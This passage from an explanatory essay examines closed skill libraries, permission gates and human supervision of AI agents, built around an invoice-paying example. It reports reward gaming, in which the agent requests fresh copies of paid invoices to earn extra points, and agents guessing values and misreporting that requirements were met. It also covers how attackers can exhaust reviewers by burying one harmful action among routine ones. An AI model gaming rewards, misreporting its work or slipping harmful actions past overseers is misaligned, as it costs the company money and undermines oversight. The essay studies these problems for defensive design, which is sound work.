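Zhang and colleagues then measured awareness of danger separately from planning skill. They rescored every plan as if all its preconditions held, so a model could get credit for avoiding danger even when its plan would not have run. Among 18 open-weight models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 per cent, while the share that avoided danger stayed between 38 and 57 per cent. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans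 worked. Three proprietary reasoning models did better, avoiding danger in 71 to 81 per cent of tasks.

A larger library also made the plans less safe. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 harmless but irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks, the share of safe, workable plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points across seven models. GPT-5-mini still produced a workable plan nearly every time, but its share of safe plans fell by 22.9 points. This is a reason to leave unneeded skills out of a library even when each is safe on its own.

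Every danger in the benchmark is an action that does harm in a particular state, so a reviewer who thought of it could have ruled it out with a precondition such as "no child is near the table". The study therefore measures how often a model compensates for a hazard that the contracts leave out. The best model tested did so about four times in five.

Newer models have done much better at obeying stated rules. In *SLoSa* (October 2026), Xu, Fan and colleagues gave models 200 planning prompts, each with an explicit rule about the whole plan, such as tightening one nut before another. The skill library was again closed. A checker tested preconditions before the rule and recorded only the first kind of failure it found.

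| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 26.5% | 31.0% |
| Broke the stated rule | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Broke a precondition | 73.0% | 55.5% |
| Missed the goal | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Unusable format | 0.0% | 10.0% |

The low rates in the second row partly reflect the order of the tests, because a plan that broke a precondition was never tested against the rule. Among the plans that could run, 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 54 and none of Claude Sonnet 5's 69 broke the rule. The researchers also had the models answer without writing out any reasoning, which probably explains some of the failed preconditions. A gate would have blocked the plans with failed preconditions, so they lowered the success rate without making the system less safe.

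The two studies used different tasks and models, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress. Together they suggest that writing hazards down is worthwhile, because models often miss a danger they have to infer but seldom break a stated rule in a plan that otherwise works.

A learned controller can lose this habit in training. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on correct plans for tasks without any special rule, then tested it on tasks with one. It broke the rule in 80 per cent of the plans that reached the goal. When they trained it on tasks where the rule made the obvious plan wrong, the figure was 0.8 per cent. A company might see the same effect if it trains its controller on routine invoices, where the obvious sequence is always fine. That is a good reason for the gate to enforce the rule too.

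### Composition with a guarantee

A plan can satisfy every rule and still fail because a skill doesn't produce the expected result. In a trial with a real robot arm, Xu and colleagues' checker accepted 19 of 30 plans for stacking blocks, and the arm completed 14 of those 19. The other five failed because the arm placed blocks imprecisely or the stack went beyond the arm's reach.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn evidence about single skills into a guarantee about the whole task. Each skill is an option with a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a learned policy. The agent can act only through this closed library of skills. For any two skills A and B, either all of A's exit states must be entry states of B, or none may be. After A succeeds, the controller therefore has a fixed, known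 set of skills it can start next, whichever exit state A reached.

The invoice library breaks this rule. After `match_to_order` succeeds, `schedule_payment` may start only if the amount is at most €10,000, so not every exit state qualifies. The designer would have to separate the outcomes, for instance with one matching skill for invoices up to €10,000 and another for larger ones.

The guarantee requires each skill to reach an exit state within its time limit with probability at least p from every one of its entry states, where p can differ between skills. Neary and colleagues compared the real system with a simple model in which each skill succeeds with exactly probability p and any failure ends the task. They proved that, for any fixed way of choosing skills, the real system is at least as likely to reach its goal as the model is. When the skills run in a fixed sequence, the model's probability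 of success is the product of their p's.

One test of this approach used a simulated labyrinth in which some rooms contained lava. The agent had to reach the goal at least 95 per cent of the time, using twelve skills that each crossed one room. The shortest route led past the lava, and the skill for the first lava room had to succeed 97 per cent of the time. Because one movement in ten went wrong at random, that skill reached only 88 per cent after all its allotted training. The system then switched to a longer route around the lava, using five skills that each had to succeed 99 per cent of the time. Together they would reach the goal 95.1 per cent of the time (0.99⁵), just above the target.

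The theorem is exact, but the researchers estimated the success rates they put into it from 300 trial runs per skill, starting from randomly chosen entry states. Even 300 runs without a failure only support a success rate of about 99 per cent, and random starts can miss a rare entry state from which the skill usually fails.

Small failure rates add up over longer tasks. A sequence of twenty skills that each succeed 99 per cent of the time will succeed only 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). For the sequence to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each skill has to succeed 99.95 per cent of the time. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 6,000 trials of each skill without a failure.

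The minimum success rate has to hold from every entry state, because an average can mislead. Suppose a skill fails in only 1 per cent of its entry states, but the skill before it nearly always ends in one of those. The two will nearly always fail in sequence, even though each looks reliable when tested separately. Multiplying the success rates underestimates reliability if the agent can recover from failures. If each of the twenty skills reports its failures, leaves everything unchanged when it fails and gets one independent second try, its success rate rises to 99.99 per cent and the sequence's rises to 99.8 per cent. The agent won't retry a skill if the failure goes unreported, which is another reason to check a skill's result with independent evidence.

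Neary and colleagues' theorem concerns success under a chosen policy, so it doesn't establish the worst-case claim. A controller with other aims could walk through the lava rooms on purpose. A simple bound covers every controller. If each permitted call has at most probability h of causing harm, whatever has happened before it, and the gate allows at most n calls, the probability of harm is at most n × h. With twenty calls and h at 0.05 per cent, the bound is 1 per cent. The condition on h is hard to meet because it must hold for `schedule_payment` even after a forged change of details. The gate can meet it only by taking earlier calls into account.

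### Limits on the whole trace

The gate can do this if it logs the trace and applies limits to it as a whole. Such limits are the natural fix for combinations that no precondition on the current state of the records would catch.

| Limit | Example | What the gate has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Total | At most €50,000 in payments in any 24 hours | The amount and time of each recent payment |
| Count | At most two requests a month to change one supplier's details | The requests for each supplier |
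| Forbidden order | No payment to an account that changed in the last 30 days, unless an employee has phoned the supplier | The date of the last change and any confirmation |
| Required step | No payment above €5,000 until an employee has inspected the invoice | Which invoices an employee has inspected |

Xu and colleagues use a similar set of rules for robots: one event must come before another, or the robot must pass through a safe intermediate position, avoid certain resources, or carry out an inspection. The rules are in a formal planning language, so a program can check a plan against them without relying on a model's judgement.

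To enforce a forbidden order of calls, the gate needs very little memory. It stores one of three conditions for each supplier: "unchanged", "changed but unconfirmed", or "confirmed". A change of account sets the condition to "changed but unconfirmed", and a phone call or the passing of 30 days then sets it to "confirmed". The gate refuses payments to any supplier whose account is changed but unconfirmed. A model checker can track this condition too, and verify that no sequence of calls leads from a forged request to a payment without a phone call or a 30-day wait. It can't verify that the employee will recognise a fraudster on the phone, or that the real supplier will notice the change within 30 days.

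Limits on total payments are cruder than rules that forbid a sequence of skills, but they also cover tricks that nobody foresaw, while a forbidden sequence prevents only the fraud its author had in mind. If employees review all payments once a week, a limit of €50,000 in any 24 hours caps the possible loss between reviews at about €350,000, whatever the controller does and however a fraudster deceives it. The limit doesn't prevent harm that doesn't involve money, such as a message that reveals a competitor's prices.

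Whether a limit works depends on how the total is counted. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can send €50,000 just before and another €50,000 just after, so the limit should apply to any 24-hour period. If the company runs two copies of the agent and each has its own counter, the real limit is twice the stated one, so the copies have to share one record. That record must also survive a restart, and the controller must not be able to change it.

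A gate that checks one call at a time can block an action but can't make the controller take one. For example, it can block payment of an invoice until the invoice has been inspected, but it can't ensure that every invoice is eventually inspected, because the controller could always do the inspection later. A checker that receives the complete plan in advance, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, can reject a plan that omits the inspection, but the executor then has to make sure the agent follows the plan.

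Several limits can also interfere with each other. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026), a robot planner drafts a separate plan for each safety rule, then writes new plans that combine the rules. Joining the drafts directly could break a rule that each had satisfied alone, so the system checks the final plan against every rule. The invoice agent could also get stuck if it must question the supplier about every doubtful invoice but may ask each supplier only two questions a month. It could not process a supplier's third doubtful invoice that month unless `refer_to_person` were exempt from both limits.

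## Whether people supervise better at the level of skills

Every call to `refer_to_person` takes an employee's time, as does reading the agent's trace afterwards. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent systems in use asked people to approve actions while the agent worked. They note that a single request to restructure part of a program can trigger dozens of approval prompts. A skill library might help by giving the supervisor fewer things to judge, each easier to understand.

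### What a supervisor might gain

Suppose the invoice agent performs 600 primitive actions in an afternoon, mostly database reads and writes, and an employee has 30 minutes to review them, or 3 seconds per action. If the same work takes 30 skill calls, the employee has a minute for each, or can spend 20 seconds on each of 25 routine calls and more than four minutes on each of the other five, which might be four payments and a change of bank details.

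The employee can skip the 20 or so actions inside a call only if reviewers judged the skill correctly when they vetted it and the gate checked its precondition. Otherwise, the employee has to open every call and read all 600 actions.

An employee can also tell from the name what `update_supplier_details` is for, whereas a write to one field of one table could have many purposes. The end of a call is a natural place to pause, because the skill's contract specifies what state the records should be in at that point. Some skills can be paired with another that reverses them, such as one that cancels a transfer still waiting in the bank's queue.

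*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve each action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. With a skill library, designers can set those points for each skill. For example, `schedule_payment` could require approval above a certain amount, while `read_invoice` could always run without it.

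### Supervising process or outcomes

Judging an agent's calls instead of its results is a kind of process supervision. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. In a process-based system, people split a task into steps they can understand and supervise those steps directly, rather than training the whole system on its final results as in an outcome-based system.

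One of Ought's examples is a system that advises on business decisions. The outcome-based version learns from returns and favours whatever looks good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, considers good in advance.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer the second version. Some tasks, such as long-range forecasting, don't provide outcomes to train on. And a system trained on an outcome measure may learn to game it, which could be catastrophic if the system is powerful enough. The invoice agent, which earned a point per payment, did this on a small scale when it learned to request fresh copies of paid invoices. An employee reviewing the request itself could have rejected it before the second payment earned the agent another point.

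A skill library allows process supervision but doesn't guarantee it. A company can confine the controller to six skills and still train it only on the number of completed payments. Supervision of the skills themselves may also be outcome-based. For example, reviewers can approve the neural-network version of `match_to_order` only on the basis of its test results.

One commenter on Ought's essay thought that limited human supervision might do more good if people used it to specify outcomes better. This has some force for payments, because "No invoice has more than one payment" is easy to state and a program can check it, while an employee might need a long time to spot a repeat payment from the calls alone.

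### Rules set in advance

The most direct test of whether people supervise better with fewer, broader decisions is an experiment from August 2026. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through the same simulated day, as it dealt with email, a calendar and an airport trip. The assistant attempted 18 actions, but the task required only 11. The other seven overreached, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

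One group approved or denied every action. A second group ruled only on the actions that a language model referred to it. A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | Standing rules |
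|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and model screening was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

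Participants set 114 of the 140 standing rules to "ask", so the rules seldom decided whether an action went ahead. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted. If they had approved prompts at the same rate as the first group, they would have blocked about 61 per cent of the overreach, slightly more than the first group did. Their higher approval rate therefore accounts for the whole gap between the groups. The experiment can't show why they approved more, partly because they saw only the actions that their own rules had sent to them for approval.

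The timings also weaken the argument based on reviewing 30 calls instead of 600 actions. The group with standing rules had 40 per cent fewer prompts but spent only about 9 seconds on each, compared with about 8 in the first group. They used most of the saved time to set the rules or finish sooner. An employee with a minute for each call may not use it, although people might take longer when their own company's money is at stake than in a simulation.

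The experiment suggests that a skill library should settle cases in the contract wherever possible. The €10,000 limit on `schedule_payment` works like "never", while `refer_to_person` works like "ask". In the experiment, every action that accessed private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of these actions without stopping any required ones. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", perhaps because they didn't know what the agent would try to do. The people who vet a closed library know every skill the agent can use before they write the rules, which gives them an advantage over the participants.

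The assistant followed a script and had no skill library. The groups also differed in ways other than the breadth of their decisions, and Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment. Without those participants, the gap was 25.0 points.

### How people read traces

Having fewer decisions to make helps a supervisor only if they can tell from the record what happened. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with twelve people, using Magentic-UI. This agent can browse the web, run code and work with files, and it was not limited to a closed library of skills.

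In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and checked the agent's work using its existing trace, which lists plan steps, actions and summaries beside screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve results were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of the six participants who got those results noticed.

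The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting a finished run. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A cited summary linked phrases to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, marked as met or unmet, and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the cited summary and 65 per cent with the specification. The specification also took longest, at almost nine minutes per task against about six and a half for the others. Each format was tested on a different set of three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

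A bare list of skill calls is most like the flowchart, which did worst. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, when the mistake was in how the agent had carried out a step.

Professional developers take a similar shortcut. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, 12 from one company. Most of them rarely watched an agent at work, and many judged its work by its plan, even though agents often depart from their stated plans. They also said that they split work into small pieces they could test separately, and that they disliked having to reread all the code whenever the agent changed something. Both remarks favour skills, because a vetted skill is already a small, tested piece and its code stays the same from one call to the next.

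In the third study, twelve new participants used both the original trace and a version that linked a specification to it. They judged 77 per cent of answers correctly with the new version and 73 per cent with the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found errors somewhat faster with the new version, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new version, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With so few participants, even that result is uncertain.

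Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside requirements added to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own report, so a requirement got one even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A closed library could improve on this, because each contract is a ready-made specification and the gate can supply the ticks. An employee might still trust them too much. In the fraud with forged bank details, "the account is the one on file" would correctly get a tick despite the fraud.

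### Confidence and missed defects

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), people also felt confident while missing mistakes. The 36 participants each had six short programming tasks and an agent that edited the code directly, without a skill library. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

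Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually done some checking, but often not the kind that could expose the defect.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a recorded result | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
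| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without such a targeted check. In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

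A contract could help at the stage where most people went wrong, by stating what to check. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) provides some evidence that this works, though for approving edits to skills and not for supervising an agent at work. Reviewers made 1,080 judgements about whether an edit had preserved a skill's behaviour. Their median time was 95 seconds when they saw only the changed text, 83 when they also saw three raw records of the agent's work, and 61 when they saw generated tests with results instead of the records. Agreement between reviewers rose from 0.34 to 0.46 to 0.61 across these three conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The tests also reduced both wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

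Even people who know what to check may stop looking. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The result is tentative because the second group had only six people. It is still worrying for a library that works well, because better skills and a better gate produce longer runs of correct calls before one that needs to be caught.

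### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a closed skill library with free action. A study that did so would have to vary two things separately, what the agent can do and how its trace presents the work:

| | Trace lists primitive actions | Trace groups actions under skill names |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts freely | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| Agent has a closed library | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |

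In condition 2, a program would group the agent's actions under headings after the run. Comparing only conditions 1 and 4 would be simpler, but if supervisors did better in condition 4, nobody could tell whether the restriction or the grouping had helped them.

The participants should be people who process invoices for a living, randomly assigned to the four conditions, with 30 minutes for each trace. Researchers would plant the same faults in every condition, including a wrong match, a repeat bill under a new number and the bank-details fraud. They should plant faults because people often disagree about which steps in a real trace are wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators examined 1,373 steps from 50 failed runs and agreed only moderately on which steps were errors (kappa = 0.538), even though they had to cite evidence for each one.

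Some faults, such as a direct write to the ledger, can't occur in a closed library, so the researchers should also run the agents without planted faults and count the losses that remain after review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, intervention quality, time, mental load and how well people recover from the problem, and the researchers should measure confidence as well.

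The study would need about 95 independent judgements of faulty traces in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 40 to 60 per cent of faults found. If one trace in 20 has a fault, that means 1,900 traces per condition, or 3,800 hours of review across all four conditions. Shorter traces or more frequent faults would reduce the review time, but would also make the task less like ordinary supervision.

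### A model of limited attention

Until someone runs such an experiment, a simulation from June 2026 gives one reason to expect that reviewing fewer, larger units would help. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. This was not a human study. After n reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

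where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C at 25, the reviewer is perfect up to the 25th review, catches 90 per cent at the 30th and only 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions proposed by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting files. The study used no skill library. A language model scored the risk of actions that simple rules couldn't settle, and the system sent every action that scored above a threshold to the simulated reviewer.

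| Capacity C | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, sending everything to the reviewer was always worse than sending about two-thirds. Turan emphasises that this result follows from the assumed formula, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The model also overestimates how well a fresh reviewer performs, since Yan's participants approved 40 per cent of overreaching actions in a session of only 18 actions.

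In the model with C at 50, an employee reviewing 30 skill calls never tires, while one reviewing 600 primitive actions catches only 20 per cent of dangerous ones from the 90th onwards. This comparison assumes that a skill call, with all its inputs and history, is no more tiring to review than a single database write. It also treats fatigue as the only problem, but in Yan's experiment people with standing rules received fewer prompts and approved more overreach.

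Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action among routine ones. With C at 25 and the harmful action hidden among 50 routine ones, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time when the system sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, and never when it sent 26 per cent. A fraudster could try the same against the invoice agent by sending dozens of slightly faulty invoices ahead of a forged one.

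The model covers tiredness within a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems also weakens the skills people need to supervise them. An employee who reads traces instead of processing invoices may gradually lose the ability to recognise a suspicious invoice.

### Names can mislead

The time saved by reading names is useful only if the names are accurate. The mail robot's Nav routine had a misleading name, since the agents used it to stay put. Names also leave out the inputs, where many mistakes occur. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. If `match_to_order` returns order 4471 instead of 4417, the trace shows the same sequence of skill names as a correct run.

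Yan separately tested an automatic classifier, which gives some idea of how far descriptions can be trusted. A language model read the name, description and input format of 100 tools and listed the kinds of action each tool could perform. Its list matched the human labels exactly for 69 tools. In a simulation across all 120 labelled tools, "never" rules based on the model's labels failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked. The human labels came from the same descriptions, and nobody ran the tools, so the test doesn't show how often the descriptions themselves were wrong.

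Each line of a trace should therefore include the inputs and independently measured results. For a payment, it could read "€4,200 to an account changed two days ago, confirmed in the bank's queue". An employee needs to know about the recent account change to suspect fraud, and would not learn of it from the skill's name or the payment amount. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for software that finds consequential choices an agent made without telling the user, including assumptions it made when its instructions were incomplete. A library makes some of these choices easier to find by turning them into inputs, but a choice made inside a skill stays hidden unless the skill reports it.

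Designers can also test a skill's name before using it. They could give employees the name and inputs, ask what the skill will change in the records, and rename it if the answers are wrong.

### A trace doesn't give reasons

Even an accurate trace records what the controller chose but not why. For example, the controller may have called `ask_supplier` for a fresh copy of an invoice because it found the scan illegible, or because it had learned the double-payment trick described earlier. The first problem needs a better scanner, while the second needs a change in training.

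Labelling a failure doesn't explain it either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification", which originated in 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handovers between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. A language model can write out its reasons, but Mitchell and colleagues note that this text may not reflect what drove the action, and that it can be impossible in practice to determine why an agent chose a tool.

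One answer is to write the controller itself as readable rules. For the invoice agent, it could use the first of these that applies:

1. If the supplier's account has changed in the last 30 days and nobody has phoned to confirm it, call `refer_to_person`.
2. If no order matches, call `ask_supplier`.
3. If an order matches and the amount is at most €10,000, call `schedule_payment`.
4. Otherwise, call `refer_to_person`.

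The trace can then record which rule produced each call. That explanation is exact because nothing else influenced the choice, but it goes back only as far as the rule's conditions. If a neural network decided that no order matched, the reason for that decision is still hidden.

Learning such rules is harder. Xu and Fekri used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit examples. Each option in their agent's closed library had a subgoal, such as reaching a room. The method starts with a very general rule, for instance that trying to reach a room always succeeds. When an attempt fails, it adds conditions until the rule no longer predicts success in that case.

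In a world of rooms, keys and locked doors, the agent learned that it could enter a neighbouring room if a corridor connected the two or if it held the matching key. In a second test, a robot had to visit coloured circles in an order it didn't know in advance. It learned that it could reach a yellow circle only after a red one, and a black circle only after a grey one. The rules also sped up learning in new layouts with more rooms or circles. The gain in data efficiency mentioned earlier came partly from letting the agent practise on the rules as well as in the real environment.

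These rules describe what the agent can do and what happens afterwards, but a table of learned values chooses the next option, as in ordinary Q-learning. A reader can work out from the rules why the agent couldn't enter a locked room, but not why it preferred one available room to another. The underlying options were also learned, and remained opaque. A human expert supplied the vocabulary, such as "connected" and "has key", and the environment provided error-free data on which statements were true. Xu and Fekri did not test whether people could use the rules to predict or correct the agent.

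A company could also keep a language model as the controller and run a set of readable rules alongside it. The employee would spend the spare minute first on the calls where the two differ, but would still not know why the model departed from the rules.

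## What capability the restriction costs

The gate and the limits on the trace also stop the invoice agent from doing some useful work. A closed library can reduce an agent's capability in four ways.

| Loss | How it affects the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| No skill exists for the task | A supplier sends a credit note, which reduces what the company owes, and no skill can record it. |
| The skill is too coarse | A supplier agrees to take half the money now and half next month, but `schedule_payment` pays only whole invoices. |
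| The skill can't stop early or adapt | An employee gets the answer by phone, but `ask_supplier` keeps looking for an email for up to five days. |
| The skill is best locally but not overall | A version of `match_to_order` trained for speed reports "no match" whenever the search is slow. Its contract allows this, but the agent then waits days for the supplier. |

The agent can still call `refer_to_person` for the credit note and the half payment, which takes an employee's time but gets the work done. A robot alone in a kitchen has nobody to refer to, so its task fails.

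### A loss that learning can't remove

Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, compared an agent that acts only through a fixed set of options with the best possible behaviour in the same environment. Let ρ* be the highest average reward per time step that any behaviour can earn in the long run, and ρ*_O the highest that any way of choosing among the options can earn. An agent's *regret* over T steps is T × ρ* minus the reward it actually collected. Fruit and Lazaric proved that

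regret = (regret compared with the best use of the options) + T(ρ* − ρ*_O)

The first term is the agent's loss while it learns to use its options. With a good learning method, it grows more slowly than T, so its average per step shrinks towards zero. The second term is the loss from the restriction itself, and it grows in proportion to T. It can't be negative, because an agent with primitive actions could copy anything the options do. Over a long run, the agent therefore loses at least T(ρ* − ρ*_O) on average, whatever learning method it uses.

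Suppose the best possible behaviour earns a reward of 0.9 a step and the best use of the options earns 0.8. Even if the agent uses its options perfectly from the start, it loses 1,000 in reward over 10,000 steps and 100,000 over a million. More training or a larger network can't reduce this loss, though a better set of options can.

The loss is measured in reward, which may not match what the company wants. If an unrestricted invoice agent earns some of its 0.9 reward by paying duplicate bills, the company is better off without that part of the reward. Andre and Russell's mail robot also earned less reward once they stopped it from misusing its navigation routine. A fall in reward after closing a library is a loss of capability only to the extent that the reward measured useful work.

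Fruit and Lazaric also worked out the effect of skills that can't stop early. Their agent crosses a square grid to reach a target, then restarts in a random square. It has four options, one for each direction. Flexible options can end after any number of steps from 1 to m, while rigid options always run for exactly m steps. With m at 5, an agent with rigid options may be unable to reach the neighbouring square until a random restart helps.

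They measured this by the grid's *diameter*, the longest expected travel time between any two squares by the best available route. Flexible options add at most m(m + 1) steps to the diameter, while rigid options can multiply it by 1 + m². When m is 5, these limits are 30 extra steps and a factor of 26. Longer journeys also slow learning, because the agent has to reach a square to find out what happens there.

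### When the loss has a limit

Restricting an agent to a closed library need not reduce its capability much if the library has a good skill for every situation. Abel (2020) stated this precisely in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* for options that each cover one cluster of states. The designer divides the states into these clusters, such as the rooms of a building. An option can start anywhere in its cluster and ends when the agent leaves. The ideal option for a cluster follows the best possible policy until the agent leaves.

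Abel proved that any one of four conditions limits the loss. In the table, N is the number of states, R is the largest reward in a single step, and the limits apply to the total discounted reward.

| Condition | Most the agent can lose |
|---|---|
| Every cluster has an option that is worth within ε of the ideal one, if the agent behaves optimally afterwards | ε / (1 − γ) |
| Every cluster has an option whose reward is within ε_R of the ideal one's, and whose discounted probability of ending in each state is within ε_T | (ε_R + N ε_T R) / (1 − γ)² |
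| The task is to reach a goal, and every cluster has an option whose probability of ending in each state after each number of steps is within τ of the ideal one's | τγN / (1 − γ)² |
| A simplified model with one state per cluster predicts the reward of every action to within ε_r and the probabilities of the next cluster to within ε_p in total, whichever options the agent picks | 2/(1 − γ) × [ε_r + γRε_p / (2(1 − γ))] |

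Suppose the reward is at most 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the total discounted reward is at most 100. If every cluster has an option whose value is within 0.05 of the ideal option's, the agent can lose at most 5.

The limits based on probabilities are much weaker. With 1,000 states, identical rewards and probabilities that differ by at most 0.00001, the second formula gives 100, which rules out nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced it with

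R/(1 − γ) − (R − ε_R) / (1 − γ + (N − 1)ε_T)

which gives about 50 for the same numbers. They also constructed a case in which the agent loses exactly this much, so nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions.

Abel's first three conditions require a good option in every cluster. A library that handles nineteen kinds of invoice perfectly has no guarantee if it lacks a suitable skill for the twentieth. This is another reason to include `refer_to_person`, which is available almost everywhere and costs the company perhaps €10 more than the ideal response. The theorem shows only that the library contains a good policy, and the controller still has to find it. Designers seldom know the ideal behaviour, but they can compare the library with what experienced employees do.

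### The room with two doors

Even when every skill does its own job as well as possible, the agent's overall behaviour can be poor. Suppose a robot has to leave a room with two doors and reach a charger elsewhere in the building. The near door is 3 steps away, and the charger is 10 steps beyond it. The far door is 5 steps away, and the charger is 4 steps beyond it. The robot's `leave_room` skill was trained with a reward for getting out quickly, so it uses the near door, and the trip takes 13 steps instead of 9.

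Behaviour is *recursively optimal* if each skill is the best by its own reward, given the skills it calls. The 13-step trip meets this definition. Behaviour is *hierarchically optimal* if no other behaviour that the library's structure allows would earn more total reward. The hierarchically optimal trip takes 9 steps, because `leave_room` could have learned to use either door. This may still not be the best trip possible. If the room had a ramp that led to the charger in 6 steps, but no skill could use ramps, the best trip within the library would still take 9 steps.

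The designer could fix `leave_room` by adding a penalty for the remaining distance to the charger, −10 at the near door and −4 at the far one. With a further penalty of 1 for each step, the totals are −13 and −9, so the skill learns to use the far door. But these penalties are right only for trips to this charger. If the robot next has to fetch something from just outside the near door, the skill still sends it through the far one.

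Recursive optimality makes skills easier to review. Each skill is optimized without regard to what comes next, so it behaves the same for every caller and reviewers can test it once. If the designer adjusts a skill to suit the rest of the task, reviewers have to test it again for each task.

Leaving the choice to the controller is usually better. With one skill for each door, the controller can learn from its own reward that the far door is better for this trip. Reviewers can still check each skill separately, and the trace shows which door the robot took. The designer could likewise split `match_to_order` into a quick search and a thorough one. These splits make the library larger and add another decision that the controller can get wrong.

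### The trouble with restoring primitive actions

Designers can eliminate the loss T(ρ* − ρ*_O) by adding every primitive action to the library as a one-step option, but the library then no longer confines the controller. For the invoice agent, a general skill that could change any record and send the bank any instruction would handle credit notes, half payments and every other unusual case. It would also let the controller pay a fraudster without calling `schedule_payment`.

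The dilemma is less severe when designers know what is missing, because they can write and vet a specific skill. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices a day and refers another 50 to employees because no skill fits, and each referral costs €10. If 30 of the 50 involve credit notes, a `record_credit_note` skill would save €300 a day. The company can compare this saving with the cost of reviewing the skill and its combinations with the other six. The remaining 20 may be 20 different problems, each too rare to justify its own skill. Such cases tempt designers to add a general skill.

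Designers can also restore only the primitive actions that don't change anything. An agent that could read the order book freely could investigate an odd invoice in ways nobody planned, but would still need a vetted skill to make any payment. It might also reveal what it read when messaging a supplier, so free reading is safest when the skills that send messages accept only a few standard texts.

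### Fixed tools and free code

In CodeAct, a 2024 design, language-model agents write their actions as executable code instead of picking from a list of tools. Coding agents now commonly work this way. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 729 tasks from three business platforms: ServiceNow, which manages IT support; GitLab, which hosts software projects; and ERPNext, which handles records such as orders and invoices. The researchers work at ServiceNow.

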